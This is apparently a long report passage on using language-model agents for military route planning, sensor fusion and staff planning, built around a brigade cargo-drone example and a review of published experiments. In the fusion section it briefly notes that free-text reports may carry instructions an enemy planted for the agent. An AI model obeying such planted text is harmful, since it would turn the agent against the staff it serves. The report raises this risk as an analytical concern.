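In a model-as-planner design, the language model writes the route itself. *Constraint-aware Path Planning from Natural Language Instructions Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such system. The model takes constraints in plain language, proposes several routes, checks them against the constraints and keeps the best. The system performs well with up to 20 locations, and the paper suggests handing the optimisation to a conventional solver for larger problems. Planning a flight over open country is a much larger problem, since a grid of 500-metre cells over an area 100 kilometres square has 40,000 cells.

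In a model-plus-solver design, the model turns the commander's intent into constraints, and conventional software finds the route. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, use the model only to interpret a pilot's instructions. Ordinary algorithms then choose the stops, plan a path around restricted airspace and bad weather, and produce the flight trajectory. The pilot can change the result at each stage. They rank this as the lowest of five levels of automation and say that current models are too limited for safety-critical flying.

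*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a test on a real drone. An operator told the drone to search three areas within 60 seconds and avoid all no-fly zones. A language model translated this instruction into a formal statement in which the drone must stay outside the no-fly zones at every moment from 0 to 60 seconds. A planner then worked out a flight that satisfied the statement.

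In either design, a separate program called a checker can test the finished route. It checks whether any segment enters closed airspace, whether the aircraft lands with its reserve and whether the blood arrives in time, and it doesn't need a language model. In a model-as-planner system, a checker can stop an illegal route, but it can't show that a better one was available, as a solver that searches the whole map can.

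The weak point of the model-plus-solver design is the model's translation of a request into formal goals and limits. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested how well six models translated goals written by video-game testers into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard formal language for planning problems. All six got more than 92% of the goals right, and the best got 96%. These are older models, and a wrong goal in a game test does little harm. If a model mistranslated the request for the cargo flight, the solver would find an excellent route to the wrong goal, and a checker using the same mistranslated limits would pass it.

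A command may also leave out information the agent needs. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), which plans spacecraft rendezvous, fills in behaviours, durations and waypoints only when the command supports them, but it gives default values to preferences and hard constraints that the command omits. It accepts a plan only after a trajectory calculation confirms that the plan is feasible and safe. On the cargo flight, the agent should show the staff every value it is about to use, in units they recognise, and mark the values that nobody specified.

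### How well models plan now

Language models have recently become much better at planning, after several years of evidence that they could not do it reliably. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares several generations of models on the same 360 planning tasks, written in PDDL, with no tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

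The old blanket claim no longer holds, but the result does not make the model the better choice for routes. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they write that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest. The cargo flight needs a route that is good as well as valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro also trailed in the two domains most like resupply, solving 30 tasks against 33 in Transport and 16 against 34 in Rovers. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, which suits a headquarters that may lose its connection to a data centre.

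*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs directly, starting from plain-language descriptions. When the model wrote the formal problem, tested it with a solver and corrected its own errors, 89.6% of the 106 test problems ended in a working plan. Models that planned alone reached at most 74.5%. Earlier, more rigid methods of translating for a solver reached only 45.3%, so adding a solver to a poor translation can be worse than having no solver. The brigade's translation should be easier than the one in this test, where the model had to infer the rules of each domain. An aircraft's rules stay the same from flight to flight, so the model would mostly need to fill in the closed areas, the deadline, the reserve and the weight.

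How well a model reasons about space depends heavily on how it receives the map. *Mind the Spatial Gap* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on real street and building data from six cities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 96% of open-ended questions correctly when given coordinates, but only 61% when it saw the same scenes as map images. Adding the image to the coordinates did not reliably help. Questions about distances and other measurements were the hardest, and the models averaged 39% on them even with coordinates. In one editing task, the model Kimi K3 had to place an object 8 to 22 metres from another and, working from the image, put it 42.8 metres away. An agent planning from a screenshot of the staff's map would be using the weaker input. A solver can measure the distances exactly.

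*Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) tested older models such as GPT-4o on mazes, so its scores are out of date. Those models almost never found a complete route through a maze 10 cells wide. Using an ordinary program to follow the corridors, which such software does well, and consulting GPT-4o only at junctions raised success by up to 92 percentage points, but success collapsed again in mazes 30 cells wide.

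It is less clear whether models can recognise that no acceptable route exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models identified only 8.9% of impossible tasks and usually attempted a plan anyway. Newer models may do much better, but Corrêa and colleagues counted solved tasks, so their results do not show whether models recognise impossible ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, give some reason for caution. They found that among open-weight models, which anyone can download, larger size and longer reasoning improved judgements about whether a single step was allowed, but barely improved judgements about which states a plan could ever reach. The largest models they tested had 27 billion parameters,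 well below the frontier.

If A* runs out of partial routes to extend, no route on that map stays within those limits, and detecting this takes no judgement. The agent can then report the failure, and the staff can consider a road convoy or ask the commander to relax a limit.

These results favour combining a language model with a solver for the cargo flight, using coordinates as the input and a separate checker at the end. The language model is most useful for reading reports and orders and for setting up several calculations to compare.

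### Changing the route in flight

An agent may need to replan when a new threat report arrives, stronger headwinds reduce the fuel reserve, another headquarters closes a block of airspace, the forward unit moves, or a doctor shortens the deadline. It should plan from the aircraft's present position using current data. *PEACE* (2026) describes a drone agent that does this by rebuilding the model's input from a fresh snapshot each time it replans. The minutes already flown count towards the deadline but do not otherwise affect the choice between the remaining routes.

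Suppose the commander has set w at 200 and the aircraft has reached the lake on route B, 20 minutes after launch. A new report raises the risk on the last leg from 2% to 20%. Continuing on route B would take 22 more minutes and cost 66.6, while a 35-minute detour at 1% risk would cost 37.0 and deliver the blood 55 minutes after launch. If the deadline is 60 minutes, the agent can propose the detour. If the deadline is 50, the detour would arrive too late, and somebody has to choose between a one-in-five chance of losing the aircraft and turning back. The concept of operations specifies who approves each kind of change.

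Small changes in the data can also change which route the agent chooses. At w = 141, it would choose route A if route A's estimated risk fell from 10% to 9%, and route B if that risk rose to 11%. Before launch, this would only annoy the staff. In flight, an agent that reacted to every update could send the aircraft back and forth, burning fuel and lengthening its exposure.

The brigade can prevent this with two rules. The agent proposes a new route only if that route beats the current one by a set margin, say five minutes of cost, and it waits at least ten minutes between changes. The waiting rule should not apply if the current route would break a hard limit. The right numbers depend on the aircraft's speed and how noisy the reports are, and a brigade would have to find them in simulation.

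A better route for one aircraft can also disrupt other people's plans. The *One-Shot* paper uses an aircraft's departure time and cruise speed to predict where it will be at each moment, then keeps its route clear of other flights. A 12-minute delay makes that prediction wrong. The aircraft may arrive in airspace that another flight now occupies, or pass over friendly air-defence crews who expected it earlier and somewhere else.

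Refuelling and escort plans depend on the same timing. If a ground crew is due to refuel the aircraft at the forward unit and then service a helicopter, a late arrival means the aircraft or the helicopter must wait. An escort aircraft that flies ahead with a camera may circle at the meeting point and run low on fuel before the cargo aircraft appears. Moving the escort to another time may leave a different flight without one. The agent should treat refuelling and escort bookings as fixed in its first search. If that search finds no route, it can look for routes that break a booking and list the units that would have to agree to the change.

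### The mission envelope for the flight

A mission envelope is the stated set of limits on an agent's area, time, tools, data and authority. The brigade has already restricted the agent's tools, so the table covers the limits on the route. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Limit | Setting | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Area and height | Corridors the commander approved, within a fixed height band | The upload tool rejects the route |
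| Arrival | Within 60 minutes of launch | The calculator drops the route |
| Fuel | Enough for 20 more minutes of flight on landing | The calculator drops the route |
| Total risk | At most a 15% chance of loss on the rest of the flight, whatever the value of w | The commander decides |
| Weight w | 200, set by the commander | The agent may show results for other values but not change it |
| Age of reports | A report more than two hours old cannot show that an area is safe | The agent requests a newer one |
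| Changes | A saving of at least five minutes of cost, and ten minutes between changes | The agent keeps the current route unless it breaks a hard limit |
| Other units' plans | No broken airspace, refuelling or escort booking | The staff agree the change with the units first |
| Lost radio link | No new route | The aircraft follows the route it has stored |

The ceiling on risk is needed because the weight w alone does not limit how dangerous a route can be. If w is low enough, the formula will rank a very dangerous route above a safer one that takes a few minutes longer.

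*PEACE* describes one way to enforce such limits outside the language model. A safety layer checks every movement command against a height band and a boundary around the take-off point before the autopilot receives it. The check is simple geometry, so engineers can verify it without studying the model. If a command would cross the boundary, the layer cancels it and returns an error, and the agent replans. If the height is out of range, the layer instead changes it to the nearest permitted value. That could endanger the cargo flight, since raising a low route by 50 metres might lift the aircraft above the ridge that hides it from the radar. The brigade's software should reject such a route and have the calculator find another.

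## How would an agent combine sensor reports into one picture?

The risk on each leg of the cargo flight depends on where the air-defence site is, and the brigade's two reports give different locations for it. Sensor fusion turns separate reports into tracks, which are running estimates of each object's position, movement and identity. Conventional software did this long before language models existed, so an agent would probably call a fusion program, as it calls the route calculator. The agent itself would choose which reports to collect and would read the ones a fusion program can't.

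### Lining up the reports and matching them

Fusion software first converts every report to the same coordinates. Anduril's *Get the content of an entity*, a page for engineers who connect equipment to the company's Lattice software, tells them to convert any height above mean sea level into height above the ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth. The two heights can differ by tens of metres, which matters when an aircraft is hiding behind a ridge.

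The software must also adjust the reports to a common time. A truck moving at 40 km/h covers 2 km in three minutes, so the software moves an old position forward along the truck's estimated course and widens the margin of error to allow for turns.

The air-defence site needs a different allowance for movement, because launchers tend to stay put for hours and then drive off. Suppose both reports place the site on the same road and give its distance from a bridge. Ninety minutes ago, a signals unit, which locates radars by their transmissions, put it at 10 km. Forty-five minutes ago, a drone crew photographed it at 13 km. The software describes each report's error by its variance, the average squared error. If it adds 1 km² per hour, the signals report's variance might go from 2.5 to 4 km², and the drone report's from 0.25 to 1 km². This steady increase is a crude way to represent a launcher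 that has either stayed or left. Better trackers keep both possibilities and weight them.

The software then has to decide which reports concern the same object, a step called association or correlation. The two reports have error variances of 4 and 1 km², so the variance of the difference between them is 5 km². If both describe the same site, they would typically differ by √5, or about 2.2 km. The actual difference of 3 km is close enough to this that the program would treat the reports as two views of one site.

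The same numbers also fit two sites 3 km apart. If there are two, merging the reports removes a real launcher from the map. Reports at 10 km and 20 km would point more clearly to two sites, since they differ by about 4.5 times the typical amount for reports of one site. A program that merged them anyway would show a single site at 18 km, where neither report placed it.

This test is only as reliable as the variances it uses. *Design Methodologies for 21st Century Entity Correlation*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, criticises current correlation tools for ignoring how sources differ in precision, limitations and origin, and warns that this makes the fused data less accurate when there are many different sources.

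### Combining positions and identities

The software combines the two positions by weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The signals report gets a weight of 1/4 = 0.25, and the drone report gets 1/1 = 1.

estimate = (0.25 × 10 + 1 × 13) / (0.25 + 1) = 12.4 km

variance = 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.8 km²

The combined estimate lies nearer the more precise report and has lower variance than either report, but only if the two reports' errors are independent.

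Finally, the software classifies the object. Suppose one in five vehicles of this size on the road is a radar vehicle and the rest are trucks. An image classifier labels 90% of radar vehicles correctly but also gives that label to 10% of trucks. If it labels the drone crew's photograph "radar vehicle", the probability that the object is a radar vehicle rises from 20% to 69%. A second photograph with the same label and independent errors would raise it to 95%, but a copy of the first should leave it at 69% because it adds no new evidence.

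### When one report arrives twice

The drone crew's report might reach the brigade through its own intelligence network and again through the air force's. If the software doesn't recognise the copy, it counts the report twice:

estimate = (0.25 × 10 + 1 × 13 + 1 × 13) / (0.25 + 1 + 1) = 12.67 km

variance = 1 / 2.25 = 0.44 km²

The brigade would get a variance of 0.44 if it received a third, independent report as precise as the drone crew's, but nobody has made such a report. The double-counted estimate has a true variance of 0.84, slightly worse than that of the correct estimate.

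The double-counting moves the site's estimated position by only 270 metres, but it has a much larger effect on the risk figure. Suppose the aircraft's corridor is safe only if the site is more than 11 km away along the measured line. Assuming bell-shaped errors, the correct estimate gives a 6% chance that the site is closer than that, while the double-counted estimate gives 0.6%. A route calculator would then accept the corridor on a risk figure ten times too low.

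Copies are hard to avoid when several headquarters fuse data separately. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) compares centralised and distributed networks. In a centralised network, the sensors send their measurements to one station, which generally produces better estimates. In a distributed network, each node makes its own estimate and shares it with its neighbours, which makes the network more robust and easier to expand. The paper also notes that the nodes often cannot work out how far their errors are related. A brigade under jamming has good reason to choose a distributed network and will then face this problem.

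Covariance intersection is a standard remedy. It combines two estimates, x₁ and x₂, without assuming that they are independent:

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

x = V × (ω × x₁/V₁ + (1 − ω) × x₂/V₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two estimates, and ω is a number between 0 and 1. In one dimension, the software normally chooses ω to minimize V. Ordinary weighting adds all the information in both estimates, whereas covariance intersection weights them by ω and 1 − ω, so two copies of one report count as one. *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (2014) treats avoiding double counting as the method's most important property.

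Suppose the brigade already has the correct estimate when the copy of the drone report arrives. The table compares the two ways of adding the copy to that estimate.

| Method | Estimate | Variance reported | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each report counted once | 12.40 km | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Copy added as an independent report | 12.67 km | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Copy added by covariance intersection, ω = 1 | 12.40 km | 0.80 | 0.80 |
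| Copy added by covariance intersection, ω = 0.5 | 12.67 km | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Setting ω = 1 gives the smallest variance and leaves the existing estimate unchanged. Even the poorer choice of ω = 0.5 doesn't overstate the precision. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the method is consistent, meaning that it does not understate the error, whatever the true relationship between the estimates. This guarantee holds only if the variances of the input estimates don't understate their errors.

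Covariance intersection loses useful information when reports are independent. With the original signals and drone reports, it would keep only the drone report, at 13 km with a variance of 1. It does better in two dimensions when each report is precise in a different direction. If one report has a variance of 1 east to west and 9 north to south, and the other has the reverse, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, compared with 0.9 if the reports are treated as independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes this larger variance as a consequence of keeping the estimate consistent.

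The brigade can avoid most of that loss by giving every original report an identifier that stays with it across networks. The software can then delete copies, combine the remaining reports with ordinary weighting, and use covariance intersection only for estimates whose origins it cannot trace.

### Lattice, a fusion platform in use now

Anduril's Lattice connects radars, cameras, drones and surveillance towers and combines their data into one picture. Davidovic (2026) writes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that the software can also recommend sending a drone for a better look when data are poor, and can assign tasks to connected equipment. Lattice uses AI, but she finds no public evidence that it is built around a language-model agent. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that Anduril is adding Numerica's Mimir program for tracking, track correlation and theatre-wide fusion,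 which suggests that specialised algorithms still do much of the fusion.

The US Army is building its Next Generation Command and Control system on Lattice. The Army announced in June 2026 that Anduril would lead the common data layer, with Lattice and Palantir's Foundry carrying data between units and the cloud (*Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). An October contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years will extend the system, starting with I Corps in the Pacific, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026). The picture still covers only what units have connected to it, and during a July test in the Mojave Desert, DefenseScoop found soldiers using new drones that had no connection to the system.

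Lattice stores each object as a record called an entity. Anduril's *Entities overview* requires every entity to have an identifier, a marker of whether it is live, and the name of the software connection that created it. An entity normally also has an expiry time, after which Lattice deletes it. The guide's sample tracks expire five minutes after creation, which suits an aircraft that a radar measures every few seconds. Whoever publishes the track of an air-defence site has to choose a much longer time, because if the site vanished from the map after five minutes without a new report, the area would look safe.

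Engineers can also record a track's position error, its last measurement time and a quality score from 0 to 15. These fields are optional, so a track can appear on the map with no stated error. An officer cannot tell from the quality score whether a track is precise but old or recent but imprecise.

In Lattice, an operator who decides that two tracks the software has merged are different objects can separate them, and Anduril states that the software will not merge them again. Lattice records whether a person or a program made each change. On the cargo flight, an intelligence officer who suspected two sites could separate the tracks to keep both on the map.

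### What an agent adds

An agent can decide which sensors to query next. Davidovic gives the example of an agent that switches to another sensor when one degrades and keeps collecting until confidence in the result is high enough. On the cargo flight, the most useful search is one that could change the route. Suppose a drone could inspect the first 11 km of the road and would spot the site 80% of the time if it were there. If the drone found nothing, the chance that the site is on that stretch would fall from 6% to about 1%. The agent can calculate this and draft the request, which an intelligence officer then approves.

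An agent can also read reports that are not in a fixed format. In one of Davidovic's invented examples, a written report mentions enemy vehicles gathering near a tree line at dusk, and an agent connects the report to unusual heat readings from the night before. A conventional fusion program would need an analyst to convert the report into structured data first.

Automatically converting free text into numbers can make a report seem more precise than it was. If a patrol writes "launcher by the old mill, early afternoon", the agent has to choose a position, a time and an error. A variance of 1 might be reasonable if the patrol stood beside the mill, but badly wrong if it looked across a valley. The agent should keep the original sentence with the numbers and mark the numbers as its own interpretation. Free text may also contain instructions an enemy has planted for the agent.

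Copies are also harder to recognise in written reports. The patrol's sighting may appear in its debrief, a battalion summary and a morning intelligence report, each worded differently and without an identifier. A program that compares only positions and times might count three independent sightings. A language model could help by detecting that all three documents describe a launcher by a mill on the same afternoon.

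Davidovic is less convincing about the limits of older fusion systems. She suggests that they would probably display only the most confident sensor's output, but the weighted average above combines all the reports without a language model. In another example, an agent recognises that a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph probably come from the same vehicle. She argues that older software would need special rules for each pair of sensors. If engineers know each sensor's typical error, though, the ordinary association test can handle the 7 mph difference. An agent is more useful when the errors are unknown, when the evidence is mostly text, or when a commander changes the question during an operation.

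The agent's memory can improve later searches. For example, it might record that a particular radar gives false readings in the valley and give that radar less weight there next time. The brigade would need to check such records, since false readings on one night of heavy rain could make the agent discount a good sensor for weeks. More broadly, Davidovic argues that the features that make such agents useful for fusion also displace human judgement.

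### An agent that chooses its own evidence

Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the common operating picture for a group of warships. It draws on radar, aircraft, allied reports and acoustic sensors that detect submarines, and queries whichever sources it expects to fill the gaps. The agent "grades its own picture", in the words of the vignette's title, because it decides where the gaps are, how to fill them and when the picture is complete.

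On the cargo flight, an agent that expects the site at 12.4 km might request photographs only of that stretch. If a photograph showed a radar vehicle there, the agent would report the gap closed and miss a second site at 10 km, even though the original signals report pointed there. The finished picture would not show whether the rest of the road had been searched and found empty or never searched at all.

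The agent's freedom to choose sensors also makes test results hard to interpret. If testers run the same scenario in clear weather and in fog, the agent may switch from cameras to radar in the fog and produce worse estimates. The testers can't tell whether the fog or a poor choice of radar caused the decline, because both the weather and the sensors changed.

The brigade already requires a list of every source searched. It could also set a minimum search that the agent must complete on every flight, covering the whole road and all the main report databases, and let the agent add to it. An intelligence officer could occasionally build a picture from a separate selection of sources and compare it with the agent's. This would take staff time and some sensor hours, but it could reveal a site that the agent never looked for.

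### Separating observations from inferences

Another vignette by Richard and colleagues describes the same naval agent during a change of watch. The relieving officer inherits an up-to-date picture, but the agent has mixed its own inferences with the original observations. The officer cannot tell them apart and so has difficulty judging how far to trust the picture. Wiping or freezing the agent's memory would defeat the agent's purpose of keeping the picture current across shifts. Because the software version has not changed, nothing prompts anyone to retest the agent.

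Suppose the cargo flight's agent writes two notes before midnight. In one, it records the site at 12.4 km, a figure calculated from two reports. In the other, it writes that the site will probably stay there overnight, because an intercepted message mentioned a delayed fuel truck. By morning, the word "probably" may be missing from a summary, and an officer may plan a flight around a site that moved hours earlier.

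The agent can also mistake its own notes for new evidence. If it retrieves its saved estimate of "12.4 km, variance 0.8" and combines that with the existing track as an independent report, the variance falls to 0.4. If it saves the result and repeats the mistake on the next shift, the variance falls to 0.2, even though nobody has looked at the site in the meantime.

To prevent this, the system can store observations and inferences in separate records. Each observation record would include the source, the time and the original image or text. Each inference record would list the observations behind it and the program or person that made it. The fusion program would accept only observations as evidence and recalculate the track from them. If the signals unit withdrew its report, the system could find and flag every inference that relied on it.

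### What the display has to show

A single map symbol cannot show all of this information, so the table lists what an officer should be able to see about the air-defence site before approving a route.

| Information | Example for the site | Mistake it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Position and error | 12.4 km; 95% range from 10.6 to 14.2 km | Treating the site as a fixed point |
| Original sources | One signals report and one drone report, which arrived twice | Counting three messages as three sightings |
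| Age of each observation | 90 minutes and 45 minutes | Trusting a symbol because the software refreshed it recently |
| Identity | Radar vehicle, 69% likely, from one photograph | Treating a possible truck as a confirmed launcher |
| Observed or inferred | Position calculated; "staying overnight" inferred by the agent | Planning around a guess |
| Other explanations | Two sites, near 10 km and 13 km | Losing a real site in a merger |
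| Gaps | No search of the first 9 km of road | Reading a blank area as safe |
| Changes | Reports merged automatically; no officer has checked | Assuming that somebody reviewed the match |

Age needs particular care because a record can be newer than the observation in it. Lattice has separate fields for the time of the latest measurement and the time the source system last changed its data. If a display used only the time of the last change, a system that rewrote an old sighting every five minutes would make it look fresh.

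Symbols can also make an uncertain identification look certain. Anduril's list of Lattice icons includes a "possible car", a "possible person" and a surface-to-air missile (SAM) site, but not a possible SAM site. The software requires an exact match, so an engineer who entered "possible SAM site" as the object's type would get a generic symbol. Unless the brigade added the uncertainty in a label, it would have to choose between a symbol that overstates the identification and one that doesn't indicate missiles.

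The map could show the error as an ellipse, fade the symbol as its latest observation ages, and draw inferred objects in outline. Officers could select the symbol to see the rest. The agent should pass the same information to the route calculator, including the possibility of two sites, because a route planned around the single position of 12.4 km would not account for the uncertainty that the staff can see.

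## Do agents make plans faster or better?

In experiments by the US Air Force and the US Army's staff college, planning software drafted plans far faster than people did. There is less evidence that the drafts were better. Most of the timings also leave out the time people need to check a draft before a commander can approve it.

Claims that AI dramatically speeds up planning are older than the current agent programmes. In 2024 Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory presented COA-GPT, which used a language model to turn a mission description into courses of action. They tried it in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II. The Army took COA-GPT to a large exercise in California in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes cutting planning from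 days or hours to seconds as the purpose, not as a measured result.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the Air Force ran a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a military software team built planning tools in short sprints, and the Air Force compared the results with those of battle managers, the operators who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Breaking Defense reported on DASH 1, and the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) covers DASH 2. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own figures for DASH 3. The DASH 2 timings come from Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that led the series, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

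| Experiment | Task | People alone | With tools | Quality, according to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Respond to problems such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft | Baseline | About seven times faster; twice as many problems handled | Three times as many valid solutions; errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2 | Choose a weapon system for a target | About 16 minutes for three options | About 8 seconds for ten options | Accuracy on par with people's |
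| DASH 3 | Develop courses of action for unfamiliar problems across several services | About 19 minutes; 48% of options valid | Under a minute | 97% of the best tool's options valid |

Breaking Defense (2025) calculated from the DASH 2 timings that the software produced 1.25 options a second and the operators one every 5.3 minutes, a 400-fold difference. The eight seconds cover only the drafting, however. Claude told The War Zone that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them. His example was an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a target under cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks.

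If an officer needs two minutes to check each option, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the operators needed to write three. If the officer stops at the first sound option, and 70% of the options are sound, the search would take about three minutes on average. The software is still faster, but by a factor of about five.

The 70% in that example comes from the Department of War's release, which states that one algorithm adjustment would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. According to the release, the software was about as accurate as the operators. Claude's remarks can be consistent with this if the operators made mistakes at a similar rate, but the release doesn't give their error rate. It also reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No crew could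 read them all, so another program would have to discard most of them, and its criteria would determine which ones the commander saw.

DASH 3 is the only one of the three with published validity rates for both sides. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. The tools had to account for risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. Henley quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, as saying that the tools were up to 90% faster and that his team saw no hallucinations (invented facts). A drop from 19 minutes to under a minute would be about 95%, so his 90% must be a rounder figure or a different comparison.

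The gap between 97% and 48% is too wide to be due to chance unless the operators wrote very few options. It is harder to tell whether the comparison was fair. Ohlund gave reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and gave them an hour under pressure. Each side received about 20 pages of material, including the commander's intent and tables of weapon performance, and the operators often forgot or misremembered it. One relatively junior operator had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real networks and data are classified, everyone worked with unclassified approximations.

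Some of this is reasonable, since staffs in a war will also face unfamiliar problems with little time. But the 48% came from people working in a hurry with data they had just seen for the first time, and an experienced staff on its own network would probably do better. The company behind the 97% tool also helped its software by cleaning up the spreadsheets and rewriting the narrative documents so that the program could read them. The published time of under a minute apparently excludes that work, which a headquarters would have to repeat or automate each time new reports arrived in a different format.

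The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, and the Air Force has not published the other scores or named the people who judged whether an option was valid. In the same interview, Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The experiment's simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. Weather could prevent the cargo flight altogether.

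Validity is also a minimal standard. The valley and lake routes for the cargo flight would both count as valid, although one carries five times the risk of the other. A commander needs one good course, and the share of valid options does not show whether people or agents produced the best one. If each human option has a 48% chance of being valid, and the chances are independent, a set of three contains at least one valid option 86% of the time.

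The Air Force has since compared crews with and without the tools in the same experiment. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a 2026 sprint in which researchers measured baseline runs, then runs with the vendors' software, and showed crews the results as they worked. This comparison is more useful to a brigade that intends to keep its staff, but the release gives no figures for speed or quality. Ohlund says later experiments will use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Plans for those problems will be harder to score as valid or invalid.

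### Fourteen students against two

The Army's Command and General Staff College tested agents on mission analysis, the second of the seven planning steps. Thad Weist, who teaches tactics at the college, and Skyler Kepley, a student there, describe the test in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students did the analysis by the usual method, while two others built agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and used them to produce a parallel briefing.

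One agent read the order, the doctrine and the commander's guidance, and listed tasks, constraints, assumptions and risks. Another analysed the enemy and the ground from the intelligence annex. A third merged their work into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement, and a fourth turned the results into slides. The students fixed each agent's role and sources in advance, so these agents had less freedom than the one on the cargo flight, which chooses its own searches.

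The larger group finished in about five hours, although the stages listed in the article add up to five and a half. The pair needed two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. The larger group therefore used roughly 70 person-hours and the pair used four. But the larger group's time includes half an hour of rehearsal, and the pair's stages include neither rehearsal nor checking.

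The article scores the agents' briefing by its "equivalence" to the students' version, with 100% meaning an exact match. The briefing scored 60% overall and 90% without the slides that depended on graphics. The section on enemy and terrain scored 30%, because the agents could describe a map overlay but not draw one.

Equivalence to the students' work is an odd measure of quality, because a better statement loses points for being different. Weist and Kepley found the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students'. If both groups had made the same mistake, the agents would have earned full marks for it. The article doesn't name the scorers or state whether they knew which group had written each briefing. Each group worked once, on one scenario, so an unusually slow group of students could account for some of the difference in speed.

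The agents also omitted elements such as risk assessments because of gaps in their instructions. The agent that made the slides could not fix these omissions because it had access only to the other agents' output, not the original order. On the cargo flight, a similar chain of agents could drop one of the two reports on the air-defence site at the first stage and still produce a tidy briefing.

The college has also worked on the map problem. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun et al., 2025) describes agents that write orders for training exercises. The models misread layouts and confused directions when the terrain was described in words. Adding a helper that drew a simplified map with only the relevant units and obstacles improved their reasoning. The study used GPT-4o, an older model, and newer models handle exact coordinates much better.

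The strongest results concern text, and two smaller reports are consistent with this. In an account published by the Modern War Institute, officers of an Army brigade describe using AI in a training rotation. It helped most with planning work that required much clerical labour but little judgement, such as extracting tasks and deadlines from a division's order. The brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. The officers call that faster than standard, but they don't compare it with a brigade doing the same task without AI.

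*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) reports a pilot study in which four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and a system running on a laptop without an internet connection took a ten-question test on target-identification doctrine. Both the analysts and the system scored eight out of ten. The system took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts, who could consult the manual, averaged 26.5. The result is encouraging, but the test consisted of multiple-choice questions about antennas and did not involve writing a plan. Dantas and colleagues have not yet tested analysts working with the system.

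### Where the 36% figure comes from

Press coverage of Thunderforge includes a claim that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work that reportedly matched or exceeded the quality of control groups' work. The Breaking Defense item relayed by *Media Monitor* attributes the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", but does not state that the teams in the test were using Thunderforge.

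*Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, a page on Scale AI's website, claims a 36% saving for mission analysis, with no accompanying study. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on the Defense One site that advertises Scale's eBook for planning staffs, applies the saving to all "strategic and operational planning time". That is a much larger claim, because if mission analysis takes 40% of a staff's planning time, finishing it 36% sooner shortens the whole process by only about 14%.

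None of these texts identifies the research organisation, the number of teams, the task or the people who judged quality. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026) calls the agents "proven" in pilot systems but leaves operational evidence to later papers. The 36% figure should therefore count as a vendor's claim. It is not implausible, since it is smaller than the savings in the Army and Air Force experiments, and a test with real control groups would be better designed than the staff college's. But without the study, outsiders cannot tell whether the figure accounts for time spent correcting the software.

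### When the first draft is wrong

A fast draft can also slow a team down. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI product running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it. When they allowed it, the players immediately asked Donovan for a plan, but the plan did not account for limits on resources.

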